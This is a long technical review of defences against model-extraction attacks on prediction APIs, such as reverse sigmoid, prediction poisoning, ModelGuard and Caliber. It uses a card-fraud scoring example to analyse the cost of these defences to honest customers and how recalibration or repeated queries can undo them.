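| CIFAR-100, unrelated photos | 44.5% | 46.0% | 46.9% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| CUB200, unrelated photos | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 57.1% |

At an L1 distance of 0.2, reverse sigmoid raised the copier's error by at most 2.9 percentage points. At 0.5, it was no better than the random alternative in five of the six tests, and 0.2 points better in the sixth.

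Reverse sigmoid caused high error rates in the copies when the researchers limited only the loss of accuracy. But it had to change the scores by an L1 distance of more than 1.0, the limit they considered a generous maximum, so they left those results out of their tables. They called the required change "unreasonably large" and the defence unusable in practice. They also noted that an operator could satisfy an accuracy limit just by raising the temperature, which flattens the scores.

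This fits the results from 2018. A mean absolute error of 0.16 or 0.17 over ten classes is an L1 distance of 1.6 or 1.7, well beyond that maximum. The IMDB distance of 0.78 is within the maximum, but it still means the average score moved by 39 points.

Other papers make similar criticisms. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the method's large changes harm the model's transparency. *MODELGUARD* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) criticises existing score-changing defences in general for balancing privacy and usefulness poorly. Both papers propose alternatives, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses. *Fusion* (2022), a system for querying a model securely, instead adopted reverse sigmoid because it adds a "small controllable perturbation" while preserving accuracy. The perturbation is controllable, but it was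 not small in the experiments where it protected the model well.

Even L1 distance can make the method look safer for a bank than it is. At the toolbox's defaults, the average distance for the five payments is only 0.18, yet the bank declines all of them. *Model Privacy* (2025) defines the harm more usefully, as the average of a loss function chosen to represent the user's interests. On these five payments, that loss is zero for a customer who needs only the top label, but $4.77 per payment for the bank.

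## Distortion under a utility limit or aimed at suspected accounts

Reverse sigmoid perturbation applies one formula to every answer, regardless of the effect on the customer. Other defences limit the harm to customers. Some cap the change to the scores and look for the change within that cap that most hinders a copier. Others distort only the answers to unusual queries or suspected accounts.

### Steering the surrogate's training

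A neural network learns in small steps. For each answer from the API, the copier's training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the surrogate's weights so that its scores move towards the answer. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, look for the answer that turns this direction furthest from the one the clean scores would have given. With y for the clean scores, ỹ for the returned ones and G for a matrix whose rows show how each weight affects the logarithm of each class's score, the objective is:

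maximise ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

The returned scores must add up to 1, and their L1 distance from the clean scores can't exceed a limit ε. The operator can also require the top label to stay the same.

Since the operator can't see the copier's network, it calculates G from a stand-in network. One with random weights worked best. The algorithm tries every answer that gives one class 100%, keeps the one that most changes the gradient's direction, and mixes as much of it into the clean scores as the utility limit allows.

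On handwritten digits, the defence reduced a copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the defended model lost less than one percentage point. On photos of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the defended model lost two points. But the defence had to change the scores by a large amount. Getting the digit copy below 80% required an L1 distance of 0.95 between the original and altered scores, although reverse sigmoid and random noise needed about 1.5. In a test on CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.1 turned the gradient by only 4.4 degrees on average, even though the operator knew the surrogate's exact weights. A limit of 1.0 turned it by 24.9 degrees.

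If a defence leaves the top label unchanged, an attacker can get around it by ignoring the scores and training on labels alone. At best, a copy trained this way was as accurate as one made from an undefended model. When the defence could change labels, the copy still lost nine points of accuracy, but honest customers also received some wrong labels.

Mazeika and colleagues replaced the angle with a simpler objective in their 2022 defence, gradient redirection. The operator picks a direction u and looks for the answer that pushes the surrogate's weights furthest along it:

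maximise (Gᵀỹ) · u, with an L1 distance of at most ε

The best answer moves up to ε/2 of probability from the classes that contribute least to the direction u to the class that contributes most. Using the same u for every query keeps the changes from cancelling out. The stand-in network is also trained on the copier's queries. In the experiments, the defence received these in one batch, but a real operator would receive them one at a time, mixed with other users' queries.

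The table shows the copier's error rate at three limits, for copiers with photos similar to the original training data.

| Defence and L1 distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.1 | 8.7% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Gradient redirection, 0.1 | 9.5% | 36.5% | 41.8% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.2 | 8.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% |
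| Gradient redirection, 0.2 | 10.1% | 37.7% | 44.6% |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.5 | 9.5% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| Gradient redirection, 0.5 | 15.5% | 44.1% | 55.6% |

Gradient redirection is the better of the two in every column, but at 0.1 it adds at most 1.5 points to the copier's error. In further tests with unrelated photos and with other defences, no defence added more than three points at 0.1.

### ModelGuard

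The two methods above assume that the copier trains on the scores he receives. Tang and colleagues assume that he first tries to reconstruct the clean scores. Their defence, ModelGuard, maximises the loss between his reconstruction and the clean scores, while keeping each answer within the L1 limit and its top label unchanged.

The operator doesn't know how the copier will reconstruct the clean scores, so ModelGuard comes in two versions. ModelGuard-W is designed for a copier who hardly changes the returned scores. It uses a linear programme to move probability from high-probability classes to low-probability ones. ModelGuard-S is designed for the best possible reconstruction, so the scores it returns are meant to reveal as little as possible about the clean ones. It keeps a list of earlier scores for each top label. The API returns the first score on the list that is within the utility limit.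 If there is none, it returns the clean score and adds it to the end of the list.

Tang and colleagues tested both versions with a limit of 1.0 against 12 combinations of query method and attack. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy of a copy trained on natural photos and the scores as the API returned them. The second is the accuracy of the best copy from any attack, including those that tried to undo the distortion.

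| Model copied | No defence | Prediction poisoning | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 classes) | 83.0% / 83.0% | 66.2% / 82.8% | 56.0% / 80.8% | 71.7% / 75.2% | 72.5% / 75.8% |
| Bird species (200) | 71.3% / 71.3% | 49.9% / 71.2% | 32.1% / 67.7% | 53.0% / 55.6% | 49.1% / 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 66.0% / 66.0% | 59.4% / 65.3% | 53.1% / 62.5% | 57.5% / 59.7% | 55.5% / 61.2% |
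| CIFAR-10 (10) | 87.3% / 87.9% | 83.6% / 87.2% | 75.1% / 85.6% | 84.1% / 85.4% | 83.5% / 86.2% |

ModelGuard-W appears very effective until the copier adapts, and then it loses most of its effect. ModelGuard-S still protects against a copier that adapts, about as well as returning only labels does. It also changes the scores less, by at most 1.0 compared with up to 1.99 for label-only answers.

On CIFAR-10, even ModelGuard-S took only 2.5 points off the best copy. Tang and colleagues explain that a model with few classes is easy to copy from its labels, so no defence that preserves the labels can do much to prevent copying. A fraud model usually has two classes, but none of these experiments included one.

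### What an L1 limit allows in a fraud system

With two classes, an L1 limit of 0.1 allows the fraud score to shift by up to five percentage points. This could raise the score of a payment with a 0.1% chance of fraud to 5.1%, and a bank with a 3.45% threshold would then decline it.

Optimised defences are also likely to use the whole allowance. A training step on a two-class surrogate can only raise or lower its fraud score for a given payment. A stand-in with random weights will often score a payment near 50%. Training on a clean score of 4% would lower that, so prediction poisoning mixes in the opposite answer, "certainly fraud", and returns 9%. ModelGuard-W makes the same change. Gradient redirection moves the score five points up or down, whichever helps push the surrogate's weights along u.

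The distortion may barely hinder the copier. A surrogate that currently scores the payment at 50% still learns to lower its score, with a training step only 11% shorter than it would be without the distortion. The bank, however, has to act on the distorted score of 9%.

The next table applies a limit of 0.1 to the five $400 payments. The last column gives the approximate L1 limit an operator would need to ensure the distortion doesn't reverse the bank's decision.

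| Clean score | Shifted up | Shifted down | Wrong decision and its cost | Safe L1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0% | Declined if up, $14.96 | 0.069 |
| 1.4% | 6.4% | 0% | Declined if up, $8.91 | 0.041 |
| 4% | 9% | 0% | Accepted if down, $2.40 | 0.011 |
| 17.7% | 22.7% | 12.7% | None | 0.285 |
| 60% | 65% | 55% | None | 1.13 |

The limit would have to be 0.011 to be safe for all five payments, about a ninth of the 0.1 limit at which gradient redirection added at most 1.5 points to the copier's error. Larger payments need even tighter limits. With a limit of 0.1, an upward shift makes the bank decline every payment above $265, however safe it is. That threshold falls to $115 with a limit of 0.2 and to $25 with a limit of 0.5.

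The L1 distance limit of 1.0 in the ModelGuard experiments would not restrict a two-class API as long as the label stays the same. Two fraud scores on the same side of 50% are always less than 50 points apart, so their L1 distance is below 1.0. ModelGuard-W could return a score just under 50% for every legitimate-looking payment, and the bank would decline them all.

ModelGuard-S would give every payment labelled "legitimate" the clean score of the first such payment it received. If that score were 1.4%, the bank would accept every later $400 payment with that label, and if it were 4%, the bank would decline them all.

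The order of the payments still matters at a limit of 0.1. If the 0.01% payment arrives first, ModelGuard-S also returns 0.01% for the payments with clean scores of 1.4% and 4%. The bank accepts all three and loses $2.40. If the 4% payment arrives first, ModelGuard-S returns 4% for all three, and the two wrong declines cost the bank $23.87. The cheaper order is more likely because very safe payments are much more common, but the operator can't guarantee it.

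### Misleading answers to unusual queries

An operator could avoid most of this harm if it could recognise a copier's queries. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) observe that many copiers lack realistic data, so they send artificial photos or photos from other collections. The model tends to be less confident about these than about the photos it was built for.

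The defence therefore looks at the highest score in each answer. If it is above a threshold τ, the API returns nearly clean scores. If it is below, the API switches to a second model that has learned to give wrong answers:

returned scores = (1 − α) × clean scores + α × misinformation

α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν × (highest score − τ)))

The researchers set ν to 1,000, which makes the switch almost immediate. Raising τ misleads more copiers, but it also misleads more of the honest customers whose cases are difficult.

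On photos of 17 kinds of flower, the copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defended models were about 91% accurate, down from 98.2% without a defence. The method works less well when the copier has suitable photos. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests with similar photos, it raised the copier's error on CIFAR-10 from 9.0% to 12.1% at an L1 distance of 0.5, while gradient redirection raised it to 15.5%.

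Low confidence has another meaning in a fraud model with two classes, where the highest score is below 70% only if the fraud score is between 30% and 70%. A threshold of 0.7, which Tang and colleagues used in their test of this defence on CIFAR-10, would leave four of the five payments' scores unchanged and replace the 60% score. If the replacement were 1%, the bank would approve a $400 payment that it should have declined, at an average cost of $246. With a threshold of 0.9, the 17.7% payment would also get a false score.

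A more sophisticated test for unusual queries might not help, because new kinds of fraud are also unusual. Kariyappa and Qureshi train their model to spread its scores evenly over the classes when an input is unlike its normal data. A fraud model trained this way would score an unfamiliar scheme near 50%, and the bank would decline the payment or have someone check it. Under adaptive misinformation, the API could instead return a confident "legitimate". It could also return a confident "fraud" for a genuine customer's first purchase abroad. This suggests that the false answers would go to the payments on which a bank most needs advice, although it is an inference from how the defence works, since the experiments used only images.

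In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a separate detector to look for artificial images. When it flags a query, the defence adds the same number r to every class's score and rescales the scores to add up to 1. They justify this by claiming that "benign users only require relative class probabilities", but the change preserves only the order of the classes, not the ratios between their scores. With r = 0.1, a 4% fraud score becomes 11.7%, so "legitimate" goes from 24 times as likely as fraud to less than eight times. No flagged query can return a fraud score below 8.3%, so a bank would decline every flagged $400 payment. Investigators could still rank payments correctly if r is the same for all of them.

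Model-Guardian kept copies of a CIFAR-10 model below 15% accuracy without reducing the original's accuracy. But once an account has sent 50,000 queries, Model-Guardian also blocks it if more than half of them look artificial. The CIFAR-10 attackers could send up to 20 million queries, so the results reflect both the distortion and the blocking.

A copier with realistic data would pass both tests. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, consider this likely, since many current models learn from broad public data that copiers can get too. They replace the model behind the API with one trained to do two things at once:

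maximise (agreement between replacement and original) − λ × (agreement between copy and original)

The copy in this formula is a simulated surrogate trained on the replacement's answers to altered versions of the operator's own data. A larger λ puts more weight on stopping the copy. The API then averages the scores of several such replacements with different designs.

The replacement model also learns from the true labels through cross-entropy, which is useful to a bank because cross-entropy (log loss) rewards accurate probabilities. The other half of the objective conflicts with this, and nothing limits how far an individual score can change. MISLEADER creates its altered data by cropping, flipping and recolouring images, and it isn't obvious how to do the same with card payments.

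### Noise for suspected accounts

*Caliber*, the 2026 defence by Wang and colleagues, targets accounts the operator suspects rather than individual queries. For these accounts, the API adds independent normal noise with mean zero and variance σ² to each logit before applying the softmax. All other accounts get undistorted scores.

The same σ can barely affect one model and ruin another, because some models produce much larger logits. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the two highest logits on a set of validation cases, take the median gap S, and express the noise relative to it:

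v = σ² / S²

They found that accuracy falls along a similar curve for every model they tested. If Ã is the remaining accuracy, rescaled so that 1 is the clean model and 0 is guessing, then:

Ã = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p)

The curve is flat at first, drops steeply around v₅₀ and levels off at c, while p determines how steep the drop is. Once the operator has fitted these three numbers, it can choose a target accuracy and calculate the noise required. On 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the resulting accuracy missed the target by 1.1% on average and by 5.0% at worst. On eight language models, the average error was 1.4%. An operator can also use a curve fitted to other models for the same task, but the average error then rises to between 3.7% and 8.8%.

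The table shows how accurate the copies were when the API kept 95%, 85% or 75% of its clean accuracy. The models in the first group classify photos into 100 categories, and those in the second answer multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Clean scores | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image model | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
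| Copy, ResNet-110 (same design) | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Copy, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| Original language model | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Smallest copy (44.1% before copying) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Middle copy (59.0% before) | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Largest copy (64.2% before) | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At 95%, the copies lose little or nothing. At 75%, the two larger language models end up slightly worse than they were before copying, so their 12,042 queries were wasted. But all three image copies are more accurate than the answers they learned from, because training on many noisy answers averages out part of the noise. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get answers that are right 47.2% of the time, while a copier would have a model that is right about half the time.

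In *Model Privacy*, a statistical analysis of model copying, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) reach a similar conclusion about independent noise. The noise stops a copier from solving for a linear model's weights exactly, but a copier can still get as close as desired by collecting more answers. They find that effective distortion has to depend on the queries.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *Caliber* that the harm to wrongly flagged customers is uneven. A customer who reads only labels is affected only when the noise changes the top label, while one who uses all the scores is affected by much milder noise. Suppose the noise changes the log-odds of each of the five payments by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.71. The 4% payment then gets the wrong label less than once in 1,000 times, but the bank makes the wrong decision about it 44% of the time.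 For the 1.4% payment, the bank is wrong 18% of the time, although the label almost never changes.

Suppose an operator wants to keep 95% of the labels correct, and nearly all payments have a clean score of 0.01%. The log-odds of that score are −9.21, so S is 9.21 and the operator needs a σ of about 4. A customer who follows the label would wrongly decline 500 of 10,000 such payments. A bank with a 3.45% threshold would decline about 1,470 of the same 10,000 and, at $14.96 each, lose about $22,000.

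Wang and colleagues warn that their way of scaling the noise works less well when scores are highly imbalanced, as they are in fraud detection. They found that noise changes labels most often when the two highest logits are close. On the multiple-choice questions, it changed 59.8% of the labels in the closest fifth of cases and 39.1% overall. In a fraud model, the close cases are payments with scores near 50%, so the labels would be least reliable for risky payments. They recommend keeping this kind of noise out of safety-critical systems.

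### How researchers measure the harm to customers

Most of these papers measure harm by the defended model's accuracy, and Kariyappa and Qureshi use no other measure. But if 0.11% of payments are fraudulent, an API that always answered "legitimate" would be 99.89% accurate while catching no fraud.

Orekondy, Mazeika, Tang and their colleagues also limit the L1 distance, which includes score changes that don't change the label. But it weights every percentage point equally, regardless of where in the score range it falls. Raising a 17.7% score to 60% is an L1 distance of 0.85 and costs the bank nothing, while lowering a 4% score to 3% is a distance of 0.02 and costs $2.40.

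Two defences with the same limit on distortion can also have very different effects. Rounding to one decimal and shifting scores five points towards 50% both change a two-class answer by at most 0.1, summed over both classes. Rounding turns nearly every calibrated fraud score into zero, so the bank accepts the payments, while the shift makes it decline everything. On 10,000 payments of $400 with 0.11% fraud, the bank would lose at most $4,620 with rounding and about $150,000 with the shift.

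Tang and colleagues chose L1 distance because they wanted a general measure, and different uses of the scores call for different ones. They suggest that operators who know how the scores will be used should consider this when setting the limit. They test one example, a program that uses the highest score to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With ModelGuard-S, the program's AUROC stayed at 0.8 or more for limits up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or more for limits up to 1.5. Label-only answers reduced it to 0.5, the level of chance.

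This does test ranking, but the result doesn't carry over to fraud. In the example of 1,000 payments, 900 score 1% and 100 score 31%. The two scores are an L1 distance of 0.6 apart and have the same top label, so at a limit of 0.75 ModelGuard-S would return one score for all the payments. The AUROC for fraud would fall from 0.85 to 0.50. Neither Tang and colleagues nor the papers on prediction poisoning, gradient redirection, adaptive misinformation and *Caliber* report calibration error or the cost of customers' decisions in their main experiments.

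*Model Privacy* provides a way to include that cost. It defines the utility loss of a defence as the average of a loss ℓ over a customer's n queries:

utility loss = E[(1/n) × Σ ℓ(clean answer, returned answer)]

The operator can choose ℓ to suit the customer. For a bank, ℓ could be zero when the clean and returned scores lead to the same decision, and otherwise the extra cost of the wrong decision. The table applies this loss to the five payments, first for the bank with $400 payments and then for a merchant with $60 payments and a threshold of 15.8%. It treats labels as scores of 0% or 100%.

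| Distortion | Average L1 distance | Loss per $400 payment | Loss per $60 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelGuard-S at 0.1, 0.01% payment first | 0.022 | $0.48 | $0 |
| ModelGuard-S at 0.1, 4% payment first | 0.026 | $4.77 | $0 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 0.031 | $0.48 | $0 |
| Five-point shift towards 50% | 0.100 | $4.77 | $0 |
| Reverse sigmoid, default settings | 0.18 | $4.77 | $3.00 |
| Labels only | 0.25 | $12.88 | $0.36 |

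Rounding changes the scores more than ModelGuard-S does when the 4% payment comes first, but it costs the bank a tenth as much. Reverse sigmoid is the worst of the six defences for the merchant, but not for the bank. An operator serving both would need to know each customer's threshold and calculate each customer's loss separately.

*Model Privacy* compares defences only at the same utility loss, and notes that an operator can easily reach a chosen loss by scaling the distortion. Reaching it is harder when customers act on thresholds, because the loss can jump after a small change in distortion. If the API adds 3.4 points to every score, the bank still accepts a $400 payment with a clean score of 0.01%, but at 3.5 points it declines every $400 payment.

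## Whether the lost information can be recovered

If a vendor adds 3.5 percentage points to every fraud score, a bank can recover the original scores by subtracting the same amount. With enough known outcomes, the bank can work out the shift itself, because about 4% of the payments scored at 7.5% will turn out to be fraudulent. If the API instead returns the same score for both safe and risky payments, the outcomes show only their average risk.

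### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to past payments with known outcomes. With s the returned score and p the corrected probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

The method assumes that the true log-odds of fraud are a straight-line function of the returned log-odds, so the bank has to estimate only the slope a and the intercept b. This assumption holds exactly if the operator has halved every logit (a = 2, b = 0), or if the model is perfect apart from having trained on only a fraction β of the legitimate payments (a = 1, b = ln β). Some analysts fit the curve to the score itself instead of its log-odds. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* shows that this version can't properly calibrate even a perfect model after undersampling, although it usually improves the scores.

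Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher returned score never means a lower risk. It sorts the payments by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the fraud rate falls from one to the next. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the result has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing function on the training data.

Histogram binning sorts payments into bins by returned score and replaces each score with the fraud rate in its bin. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) notes that the method makes no special assumption about the shape of the correction, but it treats all payments in a bin as equally risky. Binning can therefore do more harm than the defence it is meant to repair. Suppose a bank has 10,215 payments of $400, of which 10,000 have a clean score of 0.01%, 100 have 1.4%, 100 have 4%, ten have 17.7% and five have 60%. About 0.11% of them are fraudulent,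 as in the U.S. Bank simulation. If the bank sorts them into ten bins of equal size, all 215 riskier payments share the top bin with about 800 safe ones. The fraud rate in that bin is 1%, so the bank accepts everything and loses $2,090 compared with using the clean scores. To avoid this, it would need narrower bins near its threshold.

### What recalibration can restore

A strictly increasing distortion keeps different scores separate and in order, so it has an exact inverse. If a defence merges different scores into one value, recalibration can only correct that value to the average risk of the cases that share it.

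The next table shows the extra cost of wrong decisions on the same 10,215 payments. "Perfect recalibration" means the bank knows the exact fraud rate for each returned score.

| Defence | Scores taken at face value | After perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point shift towards 50% | $150,456 | $0 |
| ModelGuard-S at 0.1, 4% payment first | $150,456 | $240 |
| Reverse sigmoid, default settings | $150,456 | $860 |
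| Rounding to one decimal | $240 | $240 |
| Labels only | $860 | $860 |

Calibration decision loss, introduced by Hu and Wu in 2024 and described in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025), measures the repairable part. It is the largest gap, across all possible decisions, between what users gain by taking scores at face value and what they would gain by responding to the true rates. For this bank's single decision, the gap is the difference between the two columns.

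Most of the damage from the first three defences can be repaired. But even after perfect recalibration, the reverse sigmoid scores are no more useful to this bank than the labels.

The API returns the same score, 21.5%, for safe payments with a clean score of 0.01% and risky ones with a clean score of 17.7%. There are 1,000 safe payments for each risky one, so these 1,001 payments contain 0.1 + 0.177 = 0.277 frauds on average, a rate of about 0.028%. The bank therefore approves a $400 payment with this score. This is the right decision, because declining all 1,001 would cost about $15,000, but approving the risky one costs $62 more on average than declining it.

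The bank could try to identify the risky payment using its own data, such as the customer's purchase history. Declining the payments it hasn't ruled out is worthwhile only if they include at most four safe payments for each risky one. The bank would therefore have to rule out at least 996 of the 1,000 safe payments without ruling out the risky one, and if its data allowed that, it would have little need for the vendor's score.

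### When the ranking is reversed

Reverse sigmoid perturbation also breaks isotonic regression's assumption that the fraud rate never falls as the score rises. The API returns 11.9% for the payments with clean scores of 1.4% and 4%, which have an average fraud rate of 2.7%. The payments for which it returns 21.5% have a fraud rate of only 0.028%. Isotonic regression can't assign the lower rate to the higher score, so it merges the two groups and gives all 10,210 payments a risk of 0.08%.

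This makes no difference for $400 payments, because both groups are below the 3.45% threshold. If every payment were $2,000, the threshold would be 0.74%, and the bank should decline the group at 2.7%. Histogram binning with a separate bin for each returned score would let the bank decline that group, leaving an extra cost of $3,452 from the 17.7% payments. With isotonic regression, the bank would accept both groups, and the extra cost would be $11,441, the same as with labels alone.

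Platt scaling has a similar problem because its curve must either rise or fall throughout. A falling curve could fit the two groups but would assign almost no risk to the payments returned at 59%. According to *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022), Platt scaling and isotonic regression both assume that risk moves in one direction as the score rises, which may not hold in practice. Isotonic regression did relatively poorly in simulations in *Binary Classifier Calibration* that violated this assumption.

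### Too few frauds to learn from

Perfect recalibration requires far more outcomes than most banks can collect quickly. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* gives a rule for estimating a false-alarm rate, which works equally well for a fraud rate. To measure a rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, an analyst needs roughly

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

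cases. Suppose the bank wants to establish that the group returned at 11.9%, with its fraud rate of 2.7%, is below the 3.45% threshold. It needs about 1,900 payments with that score. Only 200 of every 10,215 payments have it, so the bank must process about 98,500 payments in total. In the credit-card test in the same paper, the calibration data contained 59,809 payments but only 103 frauds.

The scikit-learn documentation in Debian's *calibration.py* advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 cases because it tends to overfit, but at a fraud rate of 0.11%, even 1,000 payments contain only about one fraud. The minimum of ten cases per histogram bin in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) is also too low here. If ten payments in a bin each have a 4% chance of fraud, there is a 66% chance that none is fraudulent, in which case the bank would conclude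 that they carry no risk.

Platt scaling estimates only two parameters, so it needs less data. This often makes it the better choice for a small bank, provided the defence hasn't bent or reversed the relation between score and risk too much.

### Late and missing outcomes

It also takes time to learn which transactions were fraudulent. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured this delay in a working fraud system. Investigators and cardholders got only 1% of compromised cards blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but cardholders reported some unsuspected frauds weeks later.

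A merchant that relies on chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back, waits longer. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual delay before a chargeback request at nearly a month. It adds that some chargeback requests have nothing to do with fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that fraud can also go unnoticed because some cardholders rarely check their statements.

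Recalibrating too early makes payments look safer than they are. If the bank knew about only 30% of frauds after a day, payments with a 4% fraud rate would appear to have a rate of 1.2%, and the bank would start accepting $400 payments that it should decline. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's e-commerce transactions, uses such incomplete data to predict conditions in the next decision period. This shortens the wait, but the bank then depends on its forecast of how many frauds have yet to be discovered.

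A bank that uses default reverse sigmoid scores without correcting them declines every $400 payment. Declined payments produce no chargebacks, so the bank stops collecting the outcomes it needs to correct the scores. It could approve a random sample of these payments. At a fraud rate of 0.11%, approving 1,000 of them would cost about $462 in fraud, compared with $15,000 for declining them, but the bank would have only about one fraud to learn from.

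By the time the outcomes arrive, the operator may have changed the defence. Suppose the operator adds five points to every score, the bank learns to subtract them, and the operator then starts adding nine. The bank now reads a payment with a clean score of 0.01% as 4.01% and declines it. Retraining the vendor's model can cause the same problem without any defence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome a "blind period", and estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

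The bank can notice the change within a day, without waiting for outcomes, because nearly every score jumps by four points. If the mix of payments is stable and the distortion is strictly increasing, the bank can also make a rough correction by matching the new scores to the old ones by rank. The method in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* is similar and needs only legitimate payments. Credit-risk analysts have long recalibrated default probabilities from the overall default rate alone, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes.

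### The copier's best estimate

A copier who wants to undo a defence faces almost the same calculation as the bank. If the clean scores are calibrated and the defence uses nothing else, the fraud rate among payments with a given returned score equals their average clean score:

best estimate = E[clean score | returned score]

Tang and colleagues use this average, called the Bayes estimator, as the copier's strongest attack because no other estimate has a lower expected squared error. For a returned score of 21.5%, the estimate is 0.028% for both the bank and the copier if their payments have the same mix of risks. A copier who queried equal numbers of the two kinds of payment would get an estimate of 8.9%.

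Lee and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo reverse sigmoid perturbation on CIFAR-10. They assumed the attacker had 16,670 pairs of unperturbed and perturbed scores, and tried both a linear regression and a small neural network. Both recovered some of the lost information, and the network recovered more, but neither recovered all of it. A surrogate trained on the network's estimates agreed with the original model on only 22% of photos, compared with 78% for one trained on labels. A surrogate trained on the uncorrected scores had reached 40%, so the 22% may be due more to a poor attack than to the strength of the defence.

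Tang and colleagues found that reverse sigmoid was much easier to undo. They tested two attacks on it and on rounding to one decimal. The first trains a neural network to reverse the distortion, using examples that the copier makes with their own small models. The second applies the defence to many possible clean answers, keeps those that produce the returned answer, and averages them. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, which was 83.0% on Caltech256 and 71.3% on bird species without a defence.

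| Model and defence | Scores as returned | Learned inversion | Average of matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Caltech256, rounding | 79.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% |
| Bird species, reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Bird species, rounding | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |

Averaging almost completely cancelled reverse sigmoid, but the test searched only near the true clean answer to save computing time, which a copier couldn't do in practice. In the fraud example, a search near 17.7% would miss the other candidate, 0.01%, so the copier would appear to have recovered the clean score even though he can't tell from the returned score alone which candidate is right. The last column is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The learned inversion had no such help. It recovered nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost to reverse sigmoid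 on Caltech256 and about a quarter on bird species, but it lowered accuracy further against rounding.

### Asking again

An extra query can show which clean score produced a reverse sigmoid score. In the two-feature fraud model, a returned score of 21.5% can come from a clean score of 0.01% or 17.7%. A foreign card raises the log-odds of fraud by 1.08. Sending the same payment again with a foreign card lowers the returned score to 19.3% if the original clean score was 0.01%, but raises it to 40% if the clean score was 17.7%. Anyone who knows that foreign cards are riskier can therefore tell which clean score was the original. A bank can use this method just as a copier can, if the API accepts hypothetical payments.

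Repeated queries also weaken random noise. In *Caliber*, Wang and colleagues prove that averaging M answers to the same query divides the noise variance by M, and that no other method has a lower worst-case error. They then set the noise so that an image model kept 75% of its accuracy. A surrogate trained on one answer per photo reached 50.0% accuracy, and one trained on the average of 16 answers reached 60.4%, close to the 60.5% reached without noise. When the API always used the same noise for the same photo, averaging 16 answers raised the surrogate's accuracy to only 50.3%.

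The defence in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) stores its altered answers for the same reason. Inconsistent answers leak information even when the defence isn't random. Tang and colleagues tested a variant of ModelGuard-S that always returned the nearest score on its list, so the answer to a query could change as the list grew. When they repeated 50,000 Caltech256 queries, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the old and new answers reduced the error in those cases by about a third.

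A bank can average out fresh noise too. If the noise on the log-odds again has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 16 queries reduces the chance of a wrong decision on the 1.4% payment from 18% to about one in 9,000. For the 4% payment, which is much closer to the threshold, it falls only from 44% to 27%. The bank would pay for 16 queries instead of one and, for a real-time decision, would have to finish them within the hundred milliseconds or so that Nguyen and colleagues allow. It could save money by repeating only the queries with scores near its threshold.

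If the API always adds the same noise to a given input, neither the bank nor the copier can remove it by averaging repeated queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined copier can get around this by sending near-duplicates, for example by changing a payment's amount by one cent. The bank can do the same, at the same cost per query.

### Can a defence harm only attackers?

The bank does have some advantages over a copier with only an API account. It learns which payments were fraudulent, and it has customer data that it never sends to the vendor. However, a copier who runs a real shop would receive chargebacks like any other merchant.

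A copier can choose his queries and wait months to combine the answers. He may also know exactly how the defence works, since its code and default settings are public in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An operator could give honest customers the distortion formula so they can undo it, but a copier with an ordinary account would get it too.

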